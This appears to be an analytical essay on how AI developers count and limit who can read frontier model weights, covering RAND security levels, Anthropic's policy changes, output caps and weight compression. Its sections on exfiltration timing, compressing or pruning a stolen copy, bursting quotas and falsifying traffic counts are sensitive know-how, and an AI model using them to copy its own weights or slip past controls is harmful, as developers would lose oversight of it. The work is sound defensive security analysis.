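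It isn't decisive, because a company can choose whom to admit. When OpenAI moved its research jobs to more secure environments in August 2026, it gave priority to work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). Researchers can also develop a technique on an open model and bring only the finished code to the frontier model. That helps with methods, but not much with studying a behaviour that only the strongest model shows.

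### What strict rules would mean in daily work

Under a strict regime, a researcher who wanted to do anything unusual with the weights would first need a second employee, chosen at random, to inspect her code and every command in detail. If she revises her script eight times a day and each inspection takes half an hour, reviewing her work takes four hours of a colleague's day. Twenty such researchers would occupy ten reviewers full-time. The reviewers would have to understand the research well enough to spot code that hides weights in a plausible result, and people with that skill are usually researchers themselves.

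The delay would affect the researcher even more than the expense affects the company. Testing an idea would take forty minutes instead of ten, and many ideas would no longer seem worth the time. A manager could see some of this loss by counting completed experiments, but nobody can count the experiments that people decided not to try.

An even stricter company could cut both its data centre and its office off from the internet. The researcher could then no longer look up an error message, install a library or send a question to a colleague elsewhere from her desk. She might do these things on a second computer in another room, as people who work with classified material do. This would be a large change for a field in which researchers build on each other's public code every week.

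AI may reduce the work of reviewing scripts. OpenAI expects models to carry out most security work soon, and a model could inspect a script in seconds. But a company would then have to trust the reviewing model to protect its weights, which are its most valuable secret, while OpenAI and others are building safeguards against their own models.

These examples help explain the experts' split. "The low tens" is a reasonable target for the number of people who can both read the weights and take out large amounts of data, since very little of the work described here needs both. Applying that limit to everyone who runs jobs that load a frontier model would stop much of the research that companies now do.

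### Evidence from companies that have tightened access

None of the developers' statements or press reports discussed here measures how much research slows down when staff lose direct access to weights. RAND's study does not measure this either, although its experts gave widely varying estimates of what the stricter measures would cost. The evidence consists of opinions, anonymous reports and a few delays that had several causes.

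The clearest case of a developer restricting its own staff is OpenAI in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes "information tenting", under which employees may work only on projects they have been specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. To stop weights from leaking, the company also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the barriers between teams applied to code and data as well as conversations, and that OpenAI had physically isolated parts of its infrastructure.

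City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. This is the most direct claim about the downside of restricting staff, but the article names no source for it and doesn't say how much slower the work became. Tenting also differs from limiting what a job can read, because it keeps people from learning about each other's projects. That would hamper collaboration even if everyone on a project could read all its weights.

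Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Her view is somewhat more credible because she wants much stronger security than companies have now. She added that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff, some of them perhaps irreplaceable, are not US citizens. A company that limited access to people with a government clearance might therefore lose researchers it cannot do without, and the others might have to wait for clearance.

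Competition makes companies more reluctant to accept these drawbacks. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), the company disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. The concerns covered code, research documents and internal tools, so they are evidence of attitudes to security in general, not to the security of weights specifically.

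Since then OpenAI has accepted larger disruptions, mainly to contain its own models. In August 2026 it said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold afterwards. The new monitoring requires additional computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites outside experts who estimate that the computing for the Hugging Face incident investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million.

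These are the firmest numbers available, but they are little help in estimating the burden of restricting researchers. The 20 per cent is for monitoring models, and the pause would have been necessary even if every employee had been trustworthy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "further controlling access to model weights" among the company's responses, but does not separate the burden of that measure from that of the others.

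Anthropic has also delayed training, partly to improve weight security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would use the delay to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference.

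The six-week delay also can't be used to estimate the burden of restricting access, because Amodei gave two reasons for it and did not say how much time each required. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that he announced the delay in an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He may therefore have regarded some of the lost time as a benefit. Still, the decision shows that a leading developer will hold up its most important project partly to protect weights. Spending a few months on better research tools, which would let more people work without read access, might be a smaller sacrifice than that delay.

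## Who counts as having access

Suppose a laboratory announces that 15 people have access to its best model's weights. This could be true if the laboratory counted only people with access to the stored file, even if hundreds of researchers run programs that read every weight. An outsider can't judge the statement without knowing how the laboratory counted.

Imagine that 475 people at this laboratory work with the model in some way, in five groups that do not overlap.

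| Group | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Can open the stored file | 15 | 15 |
| Run arbitrary code on the loaded model, with ordinary output | 250 | 265 |
| Run arbitrary code behind an output limit | 100 | 365 |
| Write library code that other people's jobs import | 60 | 425 |
| Can only start fixed tests | 50 | 475 |

Each running total is the number of people with access under one possible counting rule, and the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. The choice of rule also changes the estimated risk of theft. If each person is 99.9 per cent likely never to steal the weights, the chance of a theft is about 1.5 per cent with 15 people and 23 per cent with 265.

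### Five ways to count

Counting only the 15 people who can open the stored file leaves out the 250 researchers whose own code can read the same weights. Fifteen is therefore an accurate count of who can open the file, but not of who has access to the weights. The narrower count is still useful because it comes straight from a permission list, so two auditors should get the same number. The people on that list can also do the most damage with the least effort, and a company that cuts it from 60 to 15 has made a real improvement.

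Adding those researchers brings the total to 265 people who could probably take a copy on their own. This is the most useful number for estimating the risk of theft, but it is less stable than a permission list. One mistake in an output limit could suddenly add the 100 people it restricts. Auditors may also disagree about how much output is enough to take a useful copy.

All 250 people with permission to start a job on the model matter for theft, because an attacker who steals an idle account can start a job from it. A count of only those who started a job last month, perhaps 90, would help a manager decide whose permission to withdraw.

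A total of 365 includes everyone who can effectively read the weights, either through the file or through their own code. It stays the same when the network rules change, and it includes the people who could take a copy if the output limit failed. But it counts someone who could remove the whole model in an afternoon the same as someone who would need many years, so a company's count would not fall even if it spent months building an output limit.

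The 60 library authors are harder to classify. Their code can read the weights too, but only when someone else's job runs it, and the version history records their changes. Counting them would also make it hard to decide where to stop, because research jobs import public packages whose authors have no connection with the laboratory.

A workable rule is to count the people who can, without anyone else's approval, change code that runs alongside the weights. If a second author has to approve every change, a dishonest author needs a dishonest or careless colleague. Suppose again that each of the 60 is 99.9 per cent likely to be honest, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dishonest is about 6 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.2 per cent. These figures overstate the protection somewhat, since an honest reviewer can miss a malicious change.

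The laboratory should count the 50 people who can only start fixed tests only if the test settings let them add code, in which case they belong with the researchers who run arbitrary code. Including them regardless would bring the count to 475, covering everyone who can cause the laboratory's machines to load the weights or whose code might run beside them. By that standard, a customer who sends a question to a chat product also has access, because the question makes the developer's servers run the model.

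I would therefore not defend any single total for every purpose, but the best answer to "How many people have access to the weights?" is 365 plus any library authors who can act alone.

 265 is the better answer to "How many people could steal them?" The numbers also respond differently when the laboratory changes its systems.

| Change at the laboratory | Can open the file | Could probably take a copy | Can read the weights |
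|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 265 | 365 |
| Removes 10 people from the file's permission list | 5 | 255 | 355 |
| Puts the 250 researchers behind an output limit | 15 | 15 | 365 |
| Moves the 250 to a restricted job interface | 15 | 15 | 115 |

A laboratory that reports only the first column has a reason to shorten the permission list but little reason to address the 250 researchers' access. It also looks far more secure than an identical rival that reports 365 people. As long as each company chooses its own rule for counting access, the most candid company will appear to have the worst security.

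### What a staff count leaves out

Some people don't have permission to read the weights but can give it to themselves. An administrator who assigns roles can add a role to their own account, and someone who edits the key service's rules can approve a new program. The laboratory should count these people as having access unless a second person has to approve such changes.

Staff at other companies may also have access, and a count of Anthropic's employees would not include them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are presumably on machines that those companies run. Whether any of their staff can read the weights depends on the protection inside the data centres.

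An AI agent that writes and runs code under a researcher's account normally has her permissions, so one person on the access list may represent dozens of programs that make their own decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes AI systems among the "insiders" whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. A complete access list would include automated identities as well as people.

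A company can also undercount the people with access by treating one set of weights as two models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. The invitation list limits who can use the model without the broader filters, but anyone who can read Fable 5's weights can also read Mythos 5's, whether or not they are on the list.

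### RAND's limits on people

RAND avoids the problem of a single total by setting a separate limit for each kind of access. At SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, RAND allows:

- up to 100 people to run arbitrary code behind an output limit;
- up to 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network;
- up to 20 people to make copies of the weights.

The limits get stricter as the access gets more dangerous. RAND doesn't specify whether the same person may appear in more than one group, so the total could be from 100 to 170 people. It also suggests, as an example, that only 50 accounts should receive an output allowance, but doesn't explain how this fits with the limit of 100 people.

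The invented laboratory meets the limit on copying if the 15 people who can open the files are the only ones who can make copies. It also meets the limit on output-limited access, with exactly the 100 people allowed. It still fails SL3 because 250 people run arbitrary code with ordinary output, and RAND has no category for that kind of access. Limiting their output would not be enough, since 350 people would then have output-limited access. If another 50 worked on an isolated network, at most 150 of the 350 researchers could keep running arbitrary code, and the other 200 would need restricted interfaces.

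RAND requires approval for library authors' changes rather than limiting the number of authors. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and it must be impossible to bypass this rule. Code that accesses the weights should use as little outside software as possible. RAND also rules out persistent access, so permissions must be renewed periodically. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights.

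RAND set the exact limits by judgement rather than calculation, and nothing suggests that the risk jumps just above 100 people. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it rewards a laboratory for moving people to safer kinds of access, even if just as many people work with the model.

### Anthropic's change of May 2025

The choice of counting rule had practical consequences in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security commitments. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which do not correspond exactly to RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, describes the aim of the ASL-3 Security Standard as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

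A footnote removes many of those employees. It divides the risk from insiders into two kinds:

- Basic insider risk comes from someone who has neither permanent nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights".
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

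"Sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on permissions, not skill. A new employee who knows little about security is a sophisticated insider if she is allowed to request access. The two definitions also overlap, since an employee who is allowed to request access but currently has none fits both, although Anthropic presumably meant to exclude her.

This makes it hard for stricter access rules to bring anyone back within the standard. Anthropic (2026) says that in October 2024 it planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that a colleague has to approve. That is a sensible precaution, but a researcher who has to request access is still a sophisticated insider.

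Anthropic based its reasons on the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. In Anthropic's view, the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" would not change the risk much. The second danger was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In that case, the company mainly worried that the model would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

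Outside critics objected that the exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that process model weights. On a natural reading, these systems include any research machine on which a job loads a model, and everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface counts as having access.

In the invented laboratory, the exclusion applies to 15 people if the phrase covers only those with permission to open the stored file. If it covers everyone who runs code on machines that hold the weights, the exclusion applies to 365 people, or 415 if starting a fixed test also counts. The phrase may or may not cover the library authors. Anthropic's argument that few employees could steal a model is much stronger if 15 people have access than if 365 do, and the company did not publish the number.

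The critics also questioned whether a company can stop criminals without defending against its own staff, since criminals often break in through an employee's account. Anthropic has a partial answer in its February 2026 risk report, which describes hardware security keys, a requirement to use approved devices, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These can stop an outsider with a stolen password but do little to restrain the employee. They work less well against someone who controls the employee's approved laptop, because that person can act from an approved device and location.

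The change is better justified for weapons than for automated research. An employee who steals a model is unlikely to hand it directly to an amateur trying to make a weapon, though a copy stolen for money could leak and spread, as Meta's LLaMA did. A model that can do research would be valuable to a rival developer, including one with weaker safeguards. Theft could therefore increase the danger from automated research even if the stolen copy never sabotages anything at Anthropic. The critics added that ASL-3 has to be adequate for every model that requires it until the next threshold, not only the weakest.

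Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The change came eight days before the company announced its first ASL-3 protections, and critics suspected Anthropic could not meet the old wording. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Anthropic may instead have met the old wording with temporary measures it did not want to keep.

In a later public discussion, an Anthropic employee defended the exclusion and said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorised to access the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. His reading would make the exclusion narrower, but it is not the published definition, and it leaves open whether permission to start a job counts as authorisation to access the weights.

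### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, was a complete rewrite. It separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that one developer cannot control the overall risk. It also dropped the detailed description of the ASL-3 Security Standard, including the footnote on insiders. Anthropic kept the term ASL-3 for its existing protections and promised to maintain or improve them.

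The exclusion still appears outside the main text. Anthropic's risk report of the same month lists sophisticated insiders among the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover and defines them as before, but the reason has changed. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against these people, while in 2026 it wrote that defending against them and against the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

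Both reasons could be true. The first is a choice of priorities, but the second is more useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a determined researcher could take the weights, because it is an admission that the defences are limited.

These employees still face controls, even though they fall outside the standard. The February report describes outbound traffic controls, central monitoring with automated alerts, and a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. People with privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. The report does not make clear whether starting an ordinary research job counts as a request for access. If it does, the approval rule applies to much of the research staff, but if the rule applies only to the stored file, it may not affect the people who run code on loaded models. Anthropic withheld part of its description of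 this control for safety reasons.

Four more versions of the policy followed between April and July 2026. They changed capability thresholds, reporting rules and outside review, but none of their listed changes brings sophisticated insiders back within the scope of ASL-3. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, the exclusion appears only in the history of past changes, so someone who reads the main text and not the risk reports would miss it.

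The industry recommendations are much stricter. Once AI can automate enough research to greatly speed up progress, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, could do little to cause a catastrophe. The company stops short of promising to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. Its plan for that stage includes keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff.

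That monitoring was incomplete in the summer of 2026. A rud.is discussion of Anthropic's August risk report notes that offline monitoring, which analyses activity after the fact, did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. A record of what people's code did would be most useful on those clusters.

The wording of these documents may also be less binding than it looks. Commenting on changes to the risk thresholds in the August report, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. That approach works badly for a definition of who has access, where one phrase can include or exclude hundreds of people, though it may be reasonable for a forecast about future models.

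### What other developers disclose

Other developers disclose even less about who can reach their weights. OpenAI's approval rules for stored weights would let it count the people who can open the file, but not the people who run jobs that load it. After the Hugging Face incident, the company said it was further controlling access to weights, but it didn't say how many people had access before or after.

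Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) came closer to the relevant distinction by proposing a security level at which nobody outside a core research team could access a model's raw weights on their own, apart from approved exceptions. It did not give the size of that team, and the 2025 version relied mainly on RAND's security levels instead.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would restrict a high-risk model to "a core research team" and a critical-risk one to "a small number of experts". These phrases suggest that Meta sees limiting the number of people with access as a safeguard, but the framework gives no number and doesn't define access, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had complied. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) instead aims to prevent a motivated thief without state backing from stealing important model information. That goal is compatible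 with almost any number of employees having read access.

None of these documents gives the number of people with access under any rule. The best public evidence is still Nevo's 2024 remark that hundreds of people had access, but he did not say which rule he used.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for silence about who has access. A list of names would help an attacker choose targets, and a breakdown by team might too. A total is much less sensitive, because knowing that 365 people can read the weights does not tell an attacker who they are, and any serious attacker already assumes that some researchers can.

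### How an outsider could check a count

A reviewer would need more than the permission list for the stored file. The most informative records are:

- the roles that allow someone to start jobs, and the people who can change those roles;
- the key service's log of every time it released a key for the weights;
- the scheduler's log of which account started each job and what code it ran;
- the approval history of libraries that those jobs import;
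- the network rules that applied to each job's output.

The reviewer can then check the records against each other. Every release of a key should match a job, and every job should match a person or an automated account in the count. If a key was released to a job that nobody can trace, the company has probably missed a route to the weights. This check works only if the logs are complete, so the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring matter.

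Records show what the rules are supposed to permit, so the reviewer should also test what each role can actually do. To avoid putting real weights at risk, the laboratory could provide a dummy model filled with random numbers, along with one ordinary account for each role. If a program submitted from an account can output a value that the laboratory placed in the dummy, people with that role have read access. The test would also show whether the supposedly fixed tests accept a user's own code. RAND's recommendations for SL3 already include giving outside security testers employee credentials so that they can test the insider threat.

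Testing one account per role is much more efficient than testing people at random. Suppose the laboratory has 2,000 other employees who should have no access. If a reviewer tests 100 of them at random and finds none with access, nearly 60 could still have it, at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing that number to 10 would take more than 500 tests. Testing by role covers most people at once, which leaves the reviewer to look for individual exceptions.

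A problem that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why a reviewer should look for missing access routes. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. Using the models without the filters is very different from reading the weights, but a reviewer who checked only the main products would have missed all of these people.

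Existing reviews could cover some of this work. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected independent checks of its threat assessment, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by outside experts. These could have included a count of people with access, but Anthropic did not ask for one. Version 3.4 provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but this review explicitly does not judge the results. Version 3.4 also has a process for outside experts to review risk reports, assess the reasoning and recommend improvements. This expert review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information from the public version, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for it.

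Reviewers in that process are not allowed to publish confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. The examples of what they must withhold don't include the number of people with access. Anthropic also shares the complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. Researchers who run jobs every day may notice an implausible number sooner than an outside expert would.

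There is a precedent for showing reviewers evidence that the public can't see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). That review concerned what the model might do, so it doesn't show how many people could read the weights.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The six are probably well placed to check a count of the people who can read the weights, especially if they can see the access records for research clusters. But their announced task does not appear to include making such a count, and employee-like access does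 not by itself include the security team's logs.

OpenAI's arrangement depends more on the terms agreed with each organisation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. None of them is publicly known to be responsible for checking who can read the weights. OpenAI could add this check to an existing agreement, provided the assessor also received the job and key records and could test an account from each role.

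## Limiting how much data can leave a research environment

In RAND's version of an output limit, called "interface alternative B", researchers send code and data to a secure server through a one-way connection. The server runs whatever code they send, and a second connection returns the results at a capped rate. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights.

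The cap covers every kind of output, including charts and error messages. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explained that this is because a program can transform the weights until the result no longer looks like weights. A filter that searches for weights might miss a disguised copy, but the cap still limits how many bytes of it can leave.

### How long a copy takes

The shortest time in which someone can take a useful copy is

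time = effective size ÷ permitted output rate

A model stored at 16 bits per weight might take up 1 TB (1,000 GB). RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because 4-bit versions of models still work reasonably well. That would reduce the copy to 250 GB. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which separate parts of the network, called experts, handle different tokens. RAND warns that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25 per cent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. In this example, that portion would be 62.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

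In RAND's example, a capped server returns 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. At that rate, copying 62.5 GB would take about 18 years. RAND also describes the limit as roughly 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 100 *bytes* per second, eight times as much. If RAND meant bits, the copy would take about 160 years.

Nevo also used 100 bits per second, and argued that people can't meaningfully process more than that. He is roughly right about text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits per second, and ordinary compression cuts that by about two-thirds.

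RAND's other example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One account would need a little over five years to export 62.5 GB, while fifty accounts together would need about 38 days. Their quotas add up to 600 GB a year, sixty times the 1 per cent ceiling for a model of this size. To stay within the ceiling, the developer would have to cut the average quota to about 17 MB a month.

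The table shows how much the answer depends on both halves of the formula. All the rows describe the same 1 TB model.

| What the thief needs | 400 KB an hour | 1% of the model a year | One 1 GB monthly quota | Fifty such quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (1,000 GB) | 285 years | 100 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4 bits per weight (250 GB) | 71 years | 25 years | 21 years | 5 months |
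| Half of that (125 GB) | 36 years | 12 years | 10 years | 76 days |
| A quarter of that (62.5 GB) | 18 years | 6 years | 5 years | 38 days |
| A hundredth of the original (10 GB) | 3 years | 1 year | 10 months | 6 days |

Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who controlled the software that runs their jobs, or someone who could change a library they all import, might be able to use all their quotas. Monthly quotas also allow bursts. If nobody has used any quota by the last day of the month, 50 accounts can send 50 GB that day and another 50 GB the next. An hourly cap on the whole system prevents such bursts.

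A long theft also gives the security team more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is *p* per day and the theft takes *T* days, then

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − p)ᵀ

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and assumes a detection chance of only 0.1 per cent a day. On that assumption, a 38-day theft succeeds 96 per cent of the time and a six-year theft about 10 per cent. The true daily chance is unknown and probably rises when the thief sends more data each day. Still, the calculation shows how a strict limit can make mediocre monitoring much more effective.

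### How small a useful copy could be

Nobody knows the effective size of a frontier model, so RAND recommends assuming that it is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less. The 62.5 GB in the example is a sixteenth of that size.

Research on pruning (deleting parts of a trained model) suggests that keeping only a quarter of the experts would not preserve all of a model's abilities. The experts hold most of the weights, so deleting a quarter of them shrinks the model by about a quarter, as *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports tests in which models could lose about half of their experts before they performed worse than the full model. Beyond that, performance fell more sharply. These tests ran the models at about 4 bits per weight, so a thief could probably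 combine pruning with lower precision at least this far, which gives 125 GB.

A thief who wants only one ability might need to steal less of the model. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) selected which experts to keep for a particular kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. Their pruned models were up to 16 percentage points more accurate than those produced by the best earlier methods, and the advantage was especially large when they deleted many experts. RAND's 25 per cent is therefore a sensible assumption for a developer worried about one dangerous skill, though it may be too pessimistic about theft of the whole model.

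Compression could further reduce the size of the weights. A thief can compress a model more than a company would for its own use, because the thief doesn't need the result to run quickly and can spend computing power after the theft to restore the model's quality. Brown and colleagues report 16-fold to 100-fold compression under these conditions with little loss of quality. In their model of an attack through a service for customers, this cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days.

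The results for individual models are less uniform than that range suggests. The best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. With half as many bits per parameter, the score fell to 48.4 per cent.

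A related model with 7 billion parameters lost far more. At 1.5 bits per parameter its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, and even at 3 bits it lost five points. It received only a twentieth as much training to restore its quality, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Other measurements in the paper suggest that they are easier to compress. The compressed weights of Llama 3 70B stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of that model, and a model whose weights are close to the originals on average can still give bad answers. A cautious developer should plan for 160-fold compression, though nobody has shown that a frontier model would still perform well after it.

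Compressing the weights sixteen-fold gives the same 62.5 GB as RAND's two discounts together, without deleting any experts. Compressing them a hundredfold gives a 10 GB copy, which would still take a year to export under the 1 per cent ceiling but six days with fifty full quotas.

All these ratios start from 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3 already stores its weights at 4 bits, so a thief could compress them less. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its 1,400 GB would shrink to about 400 GB, less than a fourfold reduction. A developer should therefore calculate its limit on outgoing data from the number of parameters, because two models that take up the same memory can compress to very different sizes.

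### Defences that alter the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights. The first was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, by 3 to 10 per cent. If this made a stolen copy 10 per cent larger, a theft that takes 38 days would take 42, so the method adds little to the protection an output limit gives.

Another defence changes the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. This could complement an output limit, which forces a thief to copy the weights in pieces. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could counter the changes, and that recovering one layer took little computing, though recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not sufficient on its own.

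They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model further. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help investigate a theft but would not slow it. If a company marked each research cluster's copy differently, it could tell which cluster a leaked model came from.

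### Where the limit has to sit

The limit has to cover every route out of the machines that can read the weights. If a cluster caps downloads to laptops but lets jobs write freely to outside storage, a thief can send a copy of the weights to that storage and collect it from there. Logs, dashboards and crash reports count as output too, and even the timing of messages can carry a little information.

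The limit also can't be placed too close to the accelerators, which exchange far more data with each other than any person needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured such traffic to learn whether a developer could prove to outsiders that it was not training large models. On two connected machines, training sent 2 to 3 GB per second from one to the other, while answering text questions averaged about 10 KB. A cap of 1 MB per second made training impractical, but just loading a model exceeded it.

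That cap would be far too loose to protect weights, since 62.5 GB could leave under it in about 17 hours. A limit that permits training across machines must be even looser. The accelerators and the weight storage therefore need fast connections to each other, with one strict limit on data leaving the whole group.

The researchers' workspace can be on either side of the boundary. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes three nested zones. The inner zone holds the weights, the middle one is for approved researchers, and the outer one connects to the rest of the world. The proposal limits how much data can leave the inner zone and how much can leave the middle one. The first limit could be higher than the second, because much research data never needs to leave the local network.

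This would make daily work easier, but the company would have to protect the middle zone almost as carefully as the inner one. If researchers log in from outside, everything on their screens counts against the outer limit. A video connection of one megabit per second uses 450 MB an hour, which would use up a 1 GB quota in a little over two hours. If they work inside the zone, the company has to stop them from carrying data out on a phone or a drive.

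The count of outgoing data must also be trustworthy. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, a program on each machine reported that machine's traffic to a central database. These reports are reliable only if the program covers every connection and nobody has altered its readings. Machines in a research cluster run arbitrary code, and a job that gained control of its machine could falsify a count kept there. Measuring the traffic on separate equipment that researchers can't program is safer, and using a connection that physically can't carry more than the limit is safer still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes such a physical cap the last line of defence for the most sensitive systems.

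### Which research results fit

Whether researchers would notice a limit depends on what they take out. These are outputs from the earlier examples of research work, with the capped server handling one person at a time.

| Output | Size | Months of a 1 GB quota | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight size in 100 layers | 400 bytes | Almost none | 4 seconds |
| A probe | 16 KB | Almost none | 2 minutes |
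| 10,000 answers from an evaluation | 80 MB | 0.08 | 8 days |
| Logs of a large training run | 2 GB | 2 | 7 months |
| A sparse autoencoder for one layer | 32 GB | 32 | 9 years |
| The activations used to train it | 16 TB | 16,000 | 4,600 years |

The evaluation is ordinary work, but it fits only one of the limits comfortably. Compressing the answers would help. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post from 2026, reports that the common program gzip reduces text such as Wikipedia articles to about a third of its size. Sending the 80 MB of answers would then take about three days.

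Summarising the results before they cross the boundary saves much more. If the grading program also runs inside, 10,000 scores at one byte each take up 10 KB, an 8,000-fold reduction. The researcher can then ask for the 50 strangest answers, which use about an hour of the server's allowance. Nevo similarly argued that the server should send the data behind a chart and let the researcher's computer draw it. An image might take up 100 KB, while the 100 numbers it displays take up 400 bytes. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend combining results inside the boundary and sending out only the necessary information.

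Summaries work less well when the researcher doesn't yet know what she is looking for. A grading program can give a low score to a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a researcher who sees only scores may mistake this for a weakness in the model. She needs to browse the answers themselves, which means taking out data she can't justify in advance. An AI model inside the environment could read all the answers and report anything odd, but she would then depend on its judgement of what is odd.

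If the 100 people whom RAND allows this kind of access shared one server's 400 KB an hour, each would get 4 KB an hour, a little over a page of text. Using the allowance left over from nights and weekends would help, but someone would still have to decide whose results go first. If each person instead had their own 400 KB an hour, together they could take out 350 GB a year, well above the 1 per cent ceiling for a 1 TB model.

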